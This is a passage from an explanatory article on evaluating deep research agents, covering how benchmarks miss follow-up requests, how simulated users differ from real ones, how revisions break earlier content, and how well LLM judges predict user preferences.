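Even with the right category shares, reweighting assumes that the benchmark questions in a category are as hard as the live ones, which may not be true. The students' questions in Kucia and Gawlik's study focused on different subjects from the generated ones, but the drop in search performance remained after Kucia and Gawlik accounted for subject. It appeared in six of the seven largest categories that the two sets shared. Reweighting by subject would have left much of the gap, because the students also worded their questions differently.

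Reweighting can't correct for a type of question that the benchmark leaves out. In Kucia and Gawlik's study, 7.5% of the students' questions were about the academic calendar, but none of the generated questions were, so there was no calendar score to weight. Leaving the category out and rescaling the other weights would mean assuming that the system handles calendar questions as well as it handles the rest.

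The same problem can make a ranking uncertain. Suppose 10% of the live queries in the invented example are template filling, which the benchmark lacks, and the other 90% keep their proportions. Agent A's total could then be anywhere from 56.7 to 66.7, depending on how well it fills in templates, and agent B's from 65.3 to 75.3. B is probably still ahead, but A would lead if it scored 100 on template filling and B scored 0.

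If the benchmark lacks a kind of question that users ask, the only remedy is to write new test questions of that kind, with a rubric that suits them. For template filling, the rubric might check whether every field has a correct value and whether the agent left a field blank when it found no reliable source. The questions should come from a random sample of live queries, reworded only as much as privacy requires. If the evaluator picks only queries that would make good test questions, the benchmark will still lack the awkward ones.

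## Checking what happens after the first report

Even a benchmark with the right mix of questions usually scores only one report per question. A user may learn something from that report and then want a different one. The person with the mosquito traps might find out that the collection interval depends on the kind of trap, and then want to know only about egg traps. If the agent handles this second request badly, the user may give it a low rating even though the first report deserved its score.

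### How requests change after reading

Traces of this appear in the Asta log within minutes or hours, much sooner than the long-term change in the mix of queries. Haddad and colleagues found that 18.8% of Scholar QA's users submitted a near-duplicate of an earlier query, with a median gap of 15.9 minutes. One person repeated a long literature review request six minutes later and added "write this in future tense". Scholar QA didn't accept follow-up questions, so anyone who wanted a change had to submit the whole request again.

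The 18.8% is only a rough guide to how many people wanted something different after reading. Another user typed "postbiotics food" and, 84 seconds later, "postbiotics in food industry". Scholar QA usually took longer than that to finish a report, so this person probably reworded the query before there was much to read. Other users resubmitted the same words. The figure could also be too low, because someone who asked only for the missing part, such as the history of a method, probably wouldn't count as repeating a query.

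Some users typed follow-up requests into the feedback box. One wrote, "Its very good but I need to add a historical component." This person would probably have given the report a thumbs up, which wouldn't have shown that anything was missing.

About half of Scholar QA's users (50.5%) also went back to an earlier report, typically 3.8 hours later. These return visits probably count in the tool's favour, but a user's needs may change between visits. Someone who wanted an overview in the morning may come back while writing a paper to find a source for one sentence.

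A test can include the user at three points: before the search, during it, and after the first report.

### Questions before and during the search

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *IDRBench*, tested whether agents write more suitable reports when they can ask questions along the way. Hiring people to answer would have been slow and expensive, so they used a simulated user, a language model that plays the part of the person asking. Their set-up has four components that most simulated users share:

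- **A hidden goal.** Feng and colleagues took 100 questions and their reference reports from DeepResearch Bench. A language model shortened each question by 10% to 90%, keeping the topic but dropping details. The agent gets the short question, and only the simulated user gets the reference report, which stands for what the person wants.
- **A prompt.** It tells the simulated user to answer in the first person, keep to the question and give general guidance without quoting or mentioning the report.
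- **A stopping rule.** The agent may start one exchange while planning, three during the search and one before writing, with one or two questions in each. It can also ask nothing.
- **A cost count.** The software records the number of exchanges and the length of the questions and answers.

Suppose the hidden report on mosquitoes is about outbreaks. An agent could learn this by asking whether the user is dealing with routine monitoring or an outbreak, but not by asking how long the report should be.

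Seven models did every task with and without questions. The score averages five measures, which mostly capture how closely the new report resembles the hidden one. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Score without questions | Score with questions | Exchanges per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 79.9 | 3.4 |
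| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.6 | 75.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.8 | 65.8 | 4.6 |

All seven models scored higher when they could ask questions, by 6.4 points on average. GPT-5.1 scored highest without questions, but Claude and Gemini overtook it with them. The gaps between these three are small, so the change in order is only weak evidence that a static evaluation could rank the wrong agent first for users willing to answer questions. Asking more questions didn't reliably produce larger gains, since Grok gained 8.0 points with about one exchange and Gemini gained 6.4 with more than three. On individual tasks, the report scored lower with questions in 19.9% of cases.

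To find out when questions help most, Feng and colleagues let two of the models ask questions at only one stage on 30 tasks. Llama gained 9.7 points from asking at every stage and 8.8 from asking only during planning, before the search. For Gemini, the gains were 4.7 and 2.1 points, so it benefited more from later questions. Planning was the best single stage for both models, even though it allowed only one exchange and the search stage allowed three.

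Asking early also helps because the user is still at the screen, whereas an agent that stops halfway through a search may wait an hour for a reply. The simulated user answers at once, and the cost count doesn't include the delay or annoyance that a question would cause a real person.

The main weakness of this test is that the hidden report is both the source of the answers and the standard for scoring. Any accurate hint should therefore bring the new report closer to the hidden one. The gains are good evidence that agents can find out what someone wants and use that information, but a report could move closer to the hidden one without becoming more accurate or more useful.

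Feng and colleagues compared the simulated user with two people, who answered Gemini's questions on ten tasks. The average score rose from 71.3 to 76.8 with the people's answers and to 78.4 with the simulated user's. The gain from asking questions was therefore about 30% larger with the simulated user than with people, though ten tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the difference.

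### Background that the user gives at the start

Many people would rather describe their situation once and come back when the report is ready. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how much that description shapes the work that follows. They gave agents pairs of requests that differed in one fact about the user. In one pair, both requests asked for a two-week backpacking trip in Southeast Asia and gave the same background, but the last sentence said the traveller was male in one and female in the other.

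A language model then read the agents' search requests and final recommendations without knowing which version of the user each agent had received. It labelled each request and recommendation as suited to the first version, the second, both or neither. Liu and colleagues used these labels to calculate a contrast, which is 1 if the agent's behaviour always differs in the expected direction and 0 if there is no difference on average. Across 110 pairs, the contrast was 0.15 for search requests and 0.83 for final recommendations.

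The agents seem to have done much the same research for both versions of the user and then adapted the advice. In 363 of 390 comparisons in a separate exploratory analysis, the agents researched the same broad subproblem for both versions. When the user had supplied two relevant facts, none of the 266 search requests reflected both, but 25 of the 29 final reports that the model could label did.

Most travellers to Southeast Asia need the same facts about visas and transport, so an agent can reasonably run similar searches for different users. Similar searches are more of a problem when a user's situation calls for its own evidence. Someone with a rare illness could get advice that mentions the illness in every section but relies on sources about healthy travellers. Users may well rate such a report highly. An evaluator can check for this mismatch by reading the agent's searches as well as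 its report.

The two contrasts aren't on the same scale, so 0.83 doesn't mean that the user's background affected the advice five or six times as much as the searches. A search request is only a few words long, so it has less room to reflect the user's circumstances. The labelling is also uncertain. The model didn't reach a definite label for 37% of the pairs of final reports, and the surviving human check covers only 13 items. The two main reviewers agreed on eight of them. Liu and colleagues scaled up the proportions from these 13 items to get their totals for 312 items per round.

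### Revising a finished report

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone sends a report back. The researchers ran LangChain's open-source agent with three models on 50 tasks from DRACO, and an LLM judge scored each report against the task's rubric.

The agent then revised its report in one of two ways. In the first, it reviewed its own work without outside help. In the second, another model looked at which rubric points the report had met and missed, worked out what had gone wrong in the research, and wrote advice on two or three themes. The advice might recommend official filings over news summaries, for example, but it didn't list the missing points. After this guided revision, the agent got new advice and revised the report again.

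| Model | First report | After reviewing its own work | After one guided revision | After two guided revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

The agent hardly improved when it reviewed its own work, although it did more research than the first time. One round of advice raised the scores by 8 to 15 points. Real users' first round of feedback may not help as much, because the model that wrote the advice had seen the results on the rubric that the judge would use again. A person who has just started reading about a subject often can't tell what is missing from a report.

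The second round of advice helped DeepSeek but made GPT-4.1's reports worse. GPT-4.1 met 219 rubric points that it had missed before and lost 281 that it had previously met. As rates, it gained 27% of the missing points and lost 24% of the ones it already had. A revision with these rates can raise or lower the total, depending on how good the report was to begin with. It helps only if:

share of points already met < gain rate ÷ (gain rate + loss rate)

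For GPT-4.1, the threshold is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.24), or about 53%. Its reports already met about 60% of the points, so another revision was likely to make them worse. DeepSeek gained 32% and lost only 9%, which puts its threshold at about 78%. Its reports met about 70% of the points, so they still had room to improve.

The results for individual tasks fit this explanation. GPT-4.1's reports that improved in the last round had averaged 44.7 before that round, and those that got worse had averaged 66.2. Chance probably contributed too, since a report that scores unusually well once tends to score lower the next time.

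Sabharwal and colleagues attribute the losses to the agent planning, searching and writing the whole report again each time, even if the advice concerns only part of it. In the last round, GPT-4.1 kept 27% of its citations and less than 2% of its five-word sequences, while DeepSeek kept 54% and 27%. Three models aren't enough to prove that keeping more text prevents losses, but the explanation is plausible.

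In a financial task about the exchange operator CME Group, a revision lowered the score from 14.0 to 10.1. The advice was to use quarterly filings, and GPT-4.1 found one of the missing quarterly figures. But it couldn't find another, so the calculations that depended on that figure failed. It also replaced a correct net income figure with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million debt from the list.

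### What a small request can break

Users often ask for much smaller changes than a better research strategy. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such requests for five agents, including OpenAI's and Perplexity's. Each request was for one missing point or a change of format, such as bullet points or a short summary at the top. People who checked a sample of the requests found them natural and specific to the report.

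The agents usually did what the request asked, most of them in over 90% of cases, but they also damaged other parts of the report. Chen and colleagues define the break rate as the share of rubric points, among those the report had fully or partly covered, that score lower after the revision. It averaged 31% for content requests and 21% for format requests. Every agent covered less of the rubric after a format change, even though that shouldn't affect the content.

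This helps explain why asking for one missing point could lower a score, while Sabharwal's broader advice raised scores. Suppose a report covers 12 of 20 rubric points. The revision adds the requested point but, at a break rate of 31%, weakens nearly four of the original 12. When Chen and colleagues put several missing points into one request, coverage rose and the break rate fell.

Reports also lost citations during revision. When asked simply to reflect on the report and revise it, Perplexity's agent returned 68% of its reports with no citations. Agents undid earlier changes too. By the fourth version, Perplexity's agent met only 66% of the requests it had received so far, although the earlier ones were still in the conversation. For example, if a user asked for a historical component and then for bullet points, the agent could remove the historical component when it added the bullet points.

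Part of the break rate may come from the judge, which can score the same passage differently on two occasions. An evaluator who repeats this test should have the judge score some unchanged reports twice and count how many points seem to break.

Chen and colleagues tried giving the revision to a separate model that was better at following editing instructions. For OpenAI's agent, this cut the break rate for content requests from 30% to 11%, and coverage rose by 5.1 points instead of falling by 3.7. However, a team that measured only coverage would have missed that the share of citations supporting their claims fell by 30 points, compared with 22 without the separate editor.

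Another approach is to change only the sections that the request affects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ScaffoldAgent*, tested this on 100 follow-up requests. Their agent scored 72.6 out of 100, compared with 59.7 for one that rewrote the whole report and 56.8 for one that restarted the research. They describe the test as preliminary, and their agent differs from the other two in more than how it revises, but the result fits the evidence that full rewrites cause much of the damage.

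An evaluator needs more than the second report's score. If the first report covers 12 points and the second covers 13, the agent might have added one point, or added five and lost four. Users who had relied on those four would notice the difference. A useful test records whether the agent met the request, what it lost from the first report, and whether the citations still support the claims.

### Simulated users compared with people

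The best evidence on whether simulated users behave like people comes from customer service. In τ-bench, a widely used test, an agent handles tasks such as returning an order or changing a flight for a simulated customer who follows written instructions. The agent succeeds if the shop's or airline's records are correct at the end. Two groups of researchers gave the same instructions to people.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A team that switched simulators between two tests could easily mistake a difference that large for progress.

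They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They had picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded with simulated customers (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time). The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, compared with an average of 50% with simulated customers, but the typical gap at a given level was 15.1 points. On the tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. At the 60% level, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

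Some of this gap would probably appear even if the simulation were perfect, because Seshadri and colleagues set the levels from five runs per task. An agent that really succeeds 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing all five. But the simulated customers matched some groups better than others. The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group.

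Conversations with people failed for different reasons than those with simulated customers. In a sample of 45 failures of each kind, the agent alone was at fault in 24% of those with people and 49% of those with simulated customers. People more often misunderstood the task or left something out. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's own mistakes and might neglect its ability to cope with a confused customer.

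Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison with 451 people, 165 tasks and 31 simulators. They combined six measures of how closely the simulators resembled people into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators were more cooperative than people, tended to give all the necessary information at the start, and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake.

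The separate measures are more informative than the index. The agent's success rate on tasks of similar difficulty differed by 8.1 points between groups of people and by 9.6 points between people and GPT-4o as the simulator, so GPT-4o predicted success almost as well as another group of people would have. In ratings, however, even the closest of the 16 simulators in the main results, Claude 3 Haiku, differed from people by about 22% of the scale on average, while groups of people differed from each other by less than 3%.

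Most of the errors in the ratings favoured the agent, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. Zhou and colleagues also found that whether the shop's or airline's records passed the automatic check was only weakly related to how people rated the conversation; a customer can, for example, get the right refund but find the agent tiresome.

Neither study tested research agents, and both used paid participants acting out a written request. People with real deadlines may be less patient. Research also has no equivalent of issuing the right refund in customer service, so success could be harder to predict.

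### When a simulated user is good enough

Simulated users work well for finding faults that anyone can confirm in the report. If an agent deletes its citations when asked for bullet points, it doesn't matter that a language model wrote the request, as long as a real user might ask for the same thing. Near-duplicate queries and comments from the agent's own log are a good source of such requests.

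Simulation also makes it affordable to look for uncommon faults. If a fault affects 5% of revisions, 60 simulated sessions have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. Feng and colleagues estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $2.22 per report when it can ask questions. At that rate, 60 sessions would cost about $133.

Finding no problems in simulated sessions is much weaker evidence than finding one. If an agent fails when users reveal their requirements one at a time, but the simulated user always states them all at once, no number of sessions will expose the problem. Varying the simulator's model and instructions helps to some extent. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite brought the results closer to those of some of the groups the simulation had matched worst. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated requests are never vague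 or contradictory, although real users' requests can be.

How many users will encounter a fault found in simulation depends on how often people make the request that triggers it. The evaluator has to estimate this from live queries, because the number of faults found in simulation doesn't measure it.

Ratings from a simulated user can't be used to estimate how satisfied real users would be. If a simulator gives an agent 4.5 out of 5, the score may be high largely because the simulator scores too generously. Comparing two agents would solve this only if the simulator overrated both by the same amount, which is doubtful. Suppose agent A asks five questions before it starts and agent B asks one. A simulated user answers all five and rates A's better-informed report more highly, but some real users would leave at the third question.

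## Checking whether an LLM judge predicts what users prefer

A judge that marks too generously can still be useful if it gives higher scores to the reports users prefer. Most teams rely on it to do so when they release the version of their agent with the higher benchmark score. They can test this by having the judge score reports that people have already rated and checking how often it ranks a pair of reports in the same order as those people did.

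### An agent that reads its user's papers

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada et al., 2026) compares LLM judges with users of MyScholarQA, a personalised research agent that extends Scholar QA. The user first picks some papers that represent their interests. A language model reads the papers and writes a profile of about 25 statements on what the user knows and believes, how they do research and write, and whom they write for. Each statement cites the papers that support it.

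When the user asks a question, the agent proposes actions that would change the report. The model writes some generic actions from the question alone and some personalised ones after reading the profile. For the mosquito question, a generic action might be to add a section on the cost of each kind of trap. A user who had picked papers on machine learning might also get a personalised action, such as searching for models that predict mosquito numbers from the weather. The user can edit or switch off any statement or action. Scholar QA's search and writing steps then produce the report and highlight the passages that carry out each action.

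The first test used simulated users. Balepur and colleagues took questions from ScholarQA-CS2 and matched each with sets of papers by computer scientists who had low, medium or high expertise in the question's subject. This gave 291 test cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged most of the results.

MyScholarQA did well. Only about 3% of the statements in its profiles contradicted the papers they cited. Its reports covered 91.4% of the required points, compared with 88.9% for Scholar QA and 89.1% for OpenAI's agent, which attempted only ten questions. It also had the most accurate citations of the six systems. It carried out 83.2% of the requested actions, compared with 93.8% for OpenAI's agent.

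The judge also compared lists of personalised actions with lists of generic ones. It chose the personalised list 91% to 95% of the time, depending on which of four models had written the lists.

Users in a pilot study showed no clear preference for the personalised actions. Five computer science students tried an early version with their own papers and questions, and they liked about 60% of the personalised actions and about 60% of the generic ones.

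These results are compatible because they measure different things. The judge compared whole lists and had instructions to pick the one that best matched the profile, while the students decided whether they wanted each individual action. A list that a model wrote from a profile should nearly always match that profile better, so the judge's choices mostly confirm that the model used the profile. Balepur and colleagues describe this measure as a consistency check. One of them also did the judge's task without seeing its answers and agreed with it 93.3% of the time. The judge was therefore reliable at matching lists to profiles, but this didn't show whether the person in the profile would want the actions.

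All five students preferred MyScholarQA's reports to Scholar QA's. Personalisation may have helped overall even though the personalised actions weren't more popular individually.

### What 21 users disliked

For the main study, Balepur and colleagues hired 21 computer scientists who already used research agents, including 19 who used OpenAI's. Each brought five papers and three questions to a 90-minute session. They spent about 45 minutes reviewing their profile, then chose actions and rated the reports while explaining their reasons aloud. One participant spent the whole session on the profile.

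The sessions produced 1,044 judgments about profile statements, proposed actions and the way the reports carried out those actions. Participants were satisfied in 73% of cases. Balepur and colleagues sorted the reasons for the rest into 20 kinds of fault and studied the nine most common ones further. The percentages below are shares of all the faults in that type of output:

| Output | Fault | Share |
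|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | A general claim about the user that fits only some of the papers | 17.9% |
| Profile | A habit of the whole field presented as personal, such as listing a paper's contributions | 12.8% |
| Profile | A false contrast, such as "You are X, not Y" when the user is Y | 12.2% |
| Action | Too narrow | 43.8% |
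| Action | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong style or format, for example when the user wanted bullet points | 25.3% |
| Report | Part of the requested action ignored | 22.8% |

Suppose someone picks five papers, one of them about bed nets and malaria, and asks the mosquito question. The person's profile might list malaria as the subject of all their work. Limiting the search to villages with bed nets would be too narrow, and adding a section on malaria vaccines would stray from the question. Both actions match the profile, so a judge that checks only for a match would approve both.

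Balepur and colleagues conclude that their offline measures missed all nine faults, but the measures seem to have given some warning of two. In the offline tests, 16% to 28% of personalised actions conflicted with the question, compared with 6% to 11% of generic ones, and the reports failed to carry out about one action in six. The tests did not identify the cases that bothered people, though. An action counted as a conflict only if following it meant ignoring the question, so one that was merely distracting would pass.

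Some of the less common faults would be hard for any judge to predict because the reasons for them aren't in the text it reads. Participants rejected some profile statements that were true but unimportant to them (8.3% of profile faults), and some actions because they doubted that the agent could carry them out (13.5% of action faults).

The participants may have made mistakes too. When a report had no highlights for an action, some assumed that the content was missing, although the agent might only have failed to highlight it. A judge that disagreed with these participants could have been right.

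### The score that four judges had to beat

Balepur and colleagues then tested whether an LLM judge could predict the complaints. For each of the nine faults, they collected the outputs that participants had disliked for that reason. They matched each disliked output with two that the same person had liked, one chosen at random and one as close as possible in style. Four language models received a definition of the fault, six worked examples and the information that the participant had seen, then predicted whether the participant had liked the output.

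Users liked two of every three outputs, so always guessing "liked" is right 66.7% of the time. A judge has to beat this majority-class baseline to show that reading the output improved its guesses. None of the four judges did so for any of the nine faults. Giving them fewer examples didn't help, and neither did removing the definition and asking only whether the user would be satisfied.

This is a poor result, but a judge can match the baseline and still know something. Suppose a judge recognises 60% of the disliked outputs and 70% of the liked ones. With two liked outputs for each disliked one, its accuracy is:

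(60% + 70% + 70%) ÷ 3 = 66.7%

The rule that always predicts "liked" is as accurate as this judge but never finds a fault, while the judge finds 60% of the faults. Half of the judge's warnings would be false alarms. That might be acceptable to a developer looking for outputs to check by hand, but it wouldn't be good enough to replace user ratings.

The tests were also small. The published percentages suggest that the smallest had 54 outputs, 18 of them disliked. Balepur and colleagues made the statistical test stricter to allow for the number of comparisons. By a rough calculation, a judge would have needed 83% to 87% accuracy on those 54 outputs to count as better than the baseline, so a fairly good judge with 80% accuracy would have failed. This probably isn't the main explanation, though, because Balepur and colleagues describe the judges in the follow-up tests as worse than the baseline.

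The study covers one agent, and all the participants were computer scientists. The judges were general-purpose models, and one trained on many real ratings might do better. The test also concerned personal fit, which the judge has the least information about. A judge that can't predict whether a profile statement will annoy someone might still pick the better of two reports.

### Predicting researchers' votes

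Zhao and colleagues tested whether LLM judges predict users' preferences with votes from SciArena, where researchers compared two answers to a scientific question, each with citations. They selected 2,000 votes with a clear winner, 500 from each of four fields, and called the test SciArena-Eval. The first answer had won half of the votes, so guessing would score 50%. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the researchers 65.1% of the time. GPT-5 reached 63.2% at its high reasoning setting and 60.6% at medium. The weakest judge reached 57.5%.

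No judge can be expected to reach 100%, because researchers also disagree with one another. A second researcher with a similar background judged 400 of the comparisons and agreed with the first 82% of the time. Researchers who repeated their own judgments at least two weeks later agreed with themselves 94% of the time. o3's accuracy was about halfway between guessing and the agreement of a second researcher. This comparison is approximate because SciArena-Eval leaves out ties, while the check on the researchers may have included them. Careless voting probably explains little of the gap, since researchers rarely contradicted their own earlier judgments.

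Other studies have found higher agreement on related tasks. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts compared each of 100 pairs of AI-written research plans. GPT-5 with extended thinking agreed with the majority in 75.3% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.9%. These figures are almost the same, but the judges differed more on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

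kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.44 for GPT-5 and 0.27 for Gemini. Given the observed agreement rates, this implies chance agreement of about 56% and 64%, respectively. Chance agreement is high when the experts and the judge both usually favor the same option, such as the plans from one of the two models. As in the MyScholarQA test, a judge could then agree with the experts quite often by always giving the more common answer.

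A judge can also agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate training compared ten pairs of reports on research by AI systems. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed 58% of the time. It also matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. With so few pairs, the 68% could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Still, 68% is more impressive here than o3's 65% on SciArena-Eval, because people apparently found it much harder to agree on these pairs. A judge's agreement with people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other on the same pairs.

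A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 short summaries that both experts and online workers had rated. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the workers'. The workers' combined ratings were reliable, so random rating doesn't explain the gap, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did. If a research agent's users are members of the public, a judge's high agreement with specialists may reveal little about what those users prefer.

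### Right about agents, wrong about reports

A judge can be wrong about many individual reports and still rank the agents correctly. Suppose users compare agents A and B on 100 questions and prefer A's report 60 times and B's 40 times. Two judges then compare the same reports. The first is wrong equally often whether the user preferred A or B. The second favours long reports, which B tends to write.

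| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A when users prefer A | 36 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Chooses B when users prefer B | 24 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Agreement with users | 60% | 62% |
| Total choices for A | 52 | 38 |
| Agent ranked first | A | B |

The first judge is wrong about 40 of the 100 pairs, but many of its mistakes cancel out. It wrongly gives 24 wins to B and 16 to A, which reduces A's lead without reversing it. If mistakes are equally likely for both agents, the general rule is:

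judge's share for A = 0.5 + 2 × (users' share for A − 0.5) × (agreement − 0.5)

Here that is 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.52, so A's lead shrinks from 20 points to four. The judge needs many questions to detect a lead that small. If the same rates applied to a new set of 100 questions, A would come out ahead about 62% of the time. With 2,000 questions, this would rise to about 96%.

The second judge agrees with users slightly more often, yet it ranks the wrong agent first. Testing on more questions would only make the wrong result look more certain. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how many mistakes a judge makes and whether they favour one agent.

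Real judges can also agree weakly with human votes on single comparisons and still rank systems well. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five judges decide about 4,000 comparisons between nine AI systems and checked the results against human votes. The median kappa for single comparisons was only 0.217. Nine systems form 36 pairs, and two of the judges ordered 34 of them the same way as the human votes. Two others matched on 30 and the last on only 21. Random mistakes alone could explain all five results. A ranking of so few systems can't show whether a judge is biased or just makes random mistakes.

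Comparing the choices of people and LLM judges can reveal a bias in the judges. *DSArena* (2026) did this with 500 pairs of reports from data science agents. People and judges disagreed about a third of the time, and their rankings of the agents matched only loosely. People chose the report from the agent that made more tool calls (uses of software tools) in 60.6% of cases, while the judges did so in 67.9% on average. People gave more weight than the judges to speed and visual clarity, and less to statistical justification. These differences would favor the same agents every time, so averaging over many questions wouldn't remove them.

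User behaviour in Asta shows a similar contrast between averages and single cases. Haddad and colleagues found somewhat higher click-through and return rates for reports that a judge rated high-quality. But more than half of users returned even after low-quality reports, so the rating alone couldn't predict individual returns better than the majority-class baseline, which guesses that every user will return. Haddad and colleagues conclude that judge-estimated quality is only one influence on what users do.

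### Rankings that agree with people

The best evidence in favour of LLM judges comes from rankings of whole systems. *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models with web search, using Gemini 3 Pro as an examiner. The examiner collects linked web pages on a current topic and uses them to write a question and a checklist. It then compares two systems' answers and asks follow-up questions, usually harder ones, until one system is clearly ahead or it reaches a limit.

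The resulting ranking had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.94 with the leaderboard based on Search Arena's votes. The two differed only in the order of the fifth and sixth systems. Only six of the 720 possible orders would match the leaderboard at least this closely, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

The match is less impressive than it looks because users had only slight preferences among most of these systems. Second and fifth place on the leaderboard were 12 rating points apart, which on the usual scale means users would choose the second system over the fifth about 52% of the time. Getting the middle of the order exactly right therefore probably involved some luck. When Gao and colleagues compared the ratings instead of the order, the correlation was 0.74.

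They also compared the leaderboard with six other benchmarks and found Spearman correlations ranging from −0.90 to 0.76. Four of these comparisons covered only four systems, which is too few to establish much. For example, the correlation with DeepResearch Bench was 0.40, and a random ordering of four systems would do at least as well three times in eight. The −0.90 is harder to dismiss because it covers six systems. It is the correlation with Deep Research Bench, a set of tasks with known answers from Bosse and colleagues. Systems that scored higher on this benchmark tended to be less popular with users, but the votes and the benchmark cover different questions, so this divergence could occur even if every answer was marked perfectly.

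The examiner also agreed closely with two experts on single comparisons. Across 64 rounds, the kappa was 0.91 between the examiner and the experts, and 0.88 between the two experts. A checklist drawn from the source pages probably made agreement easier. The experts were also checking answers to generated questions, rather than deciding which report helped with their own work.

*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared its benchmark with people's rankings of complete reports. The benchmark has 203 tasks about work and everyday life, each with about 20 rubric points. For 30 of the tasks, annotators ranked anonymous reports from seven agents by accuracy, completeness and formatting. The overall human ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the benchmark's ranking, and the two put 19 of the 21 pairs of agents in the same order. The agents' scores on all 203 tasks give a slightly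 different order, which also matches the human ranking on 19 pairs.

These correlations compare the agents' overall rankings, so they don't show how often the judge and the annotators agreed about the reports on a single task. In a separate test, the judge agreed with human experts on 84% of 402 rubric points. At that rate, it would disagree with them on roughly three points per report. The ranking can still be correct if the judge's mistakes don't consistently favour one agent.

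In *From Simple QA to Deep Research*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report even closer agreement on scores, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 between human ratings and each of three judging models on 100 tasks. Their rubrics break each task into about 100 small checks, which leaves less room for a judge's own preferences. The benchmark also covers models of very different quality, with average scores from 0.35 to 0.86 out of 1 on the most detailed version of the questions. If the ratings covered a similar range, even an imprecise judge could separate the best reports from the worst.

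*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes the same point about search systems. Adding more varied systems to a test can raise the correlation between a judge's ranking and people's, even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. A team deciding whether to release a new version usually needs a judge that can distinguish between similar systems, because the old and new versions are often close in quality.

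The two benchmarks with rubrics provide good evidence that an LLM judge can apply stated criteria much as trained people do. They provide less evidence that it can predict what users prefer, because users may care about something that isn't in the rubric. Of these three studies, only *DR-Arena* used votes from people who had asked their own questions.

Very high agreement can also come from asking people an easier question. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators reviewed a judge's scores and reasons for 254 criteria on DeepResearch Bench and called 97.5% of them reasonable. But someone who sees a score of 7 with a plausible explanation may accept it, even if they would have given a 5. Researchers can only tell whether a judge predicts people's opinions if those people give their own ratings before seeing the judge's.

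### Testing a judge on a team's own votes

A team can run this check without new users if it already has pairwise votes on reports from the agents or versions it wants to compare. It should hide those votes from the judge. The judge should see each pair twice, once in each order, as in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026). If the judge's choice changes when the order is reversed, it is responding to the reports' position.

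The team should then compare the judge's agreement with a simple baseline. In the example with agents A and B, a rule that always chooses A agrees with users 60% of the time. The first judge does no better, although it ranks the agents correctly. The team should also calculate agreement separately for the votes that each agent won. The second judge agreed with 50% of the votes for A and 80% of the votes for B, which would have revealed its bias towards B.

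About 400 votes are enough to measure an agreement rate of 65% to within five percentage points. If other users also vote on some of the same pairs, the team can measure how often users agree with each other and use that to judge how much agreement is realistic to expect from the LLM judge.

How often a judge needs to agree with users depends on what it is used for. An agreement rate of 65% may be enough for comparing two versions of an agent over thousands of questions, as long as the judge's mistakes don't favour either version. It is less satisfactory when the judge chooses which of two drafts a user will see, because users would get the draft they liked less 35% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice.

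Before replacing a judge that often disagrees with users, the team should read some of the disagreements, because votes can reflect how an answer looks on screen or how many citations it has. If users chose a report with a false claim and the judge chose the accurate one, changing the judge to agree with users more often would make it worse at checking facts.

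## Running an evaluation with real users

If a team's existing evidence doesn't explain why user ratings and benchmark results differ, the team needs to study people using the agent. Watching a few people work usually teaches the most for the time and money spent, followed by collecting blind votes, testing two versions in live use, and measuring whether people do their work better with the agent.

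### Watching people use the agent

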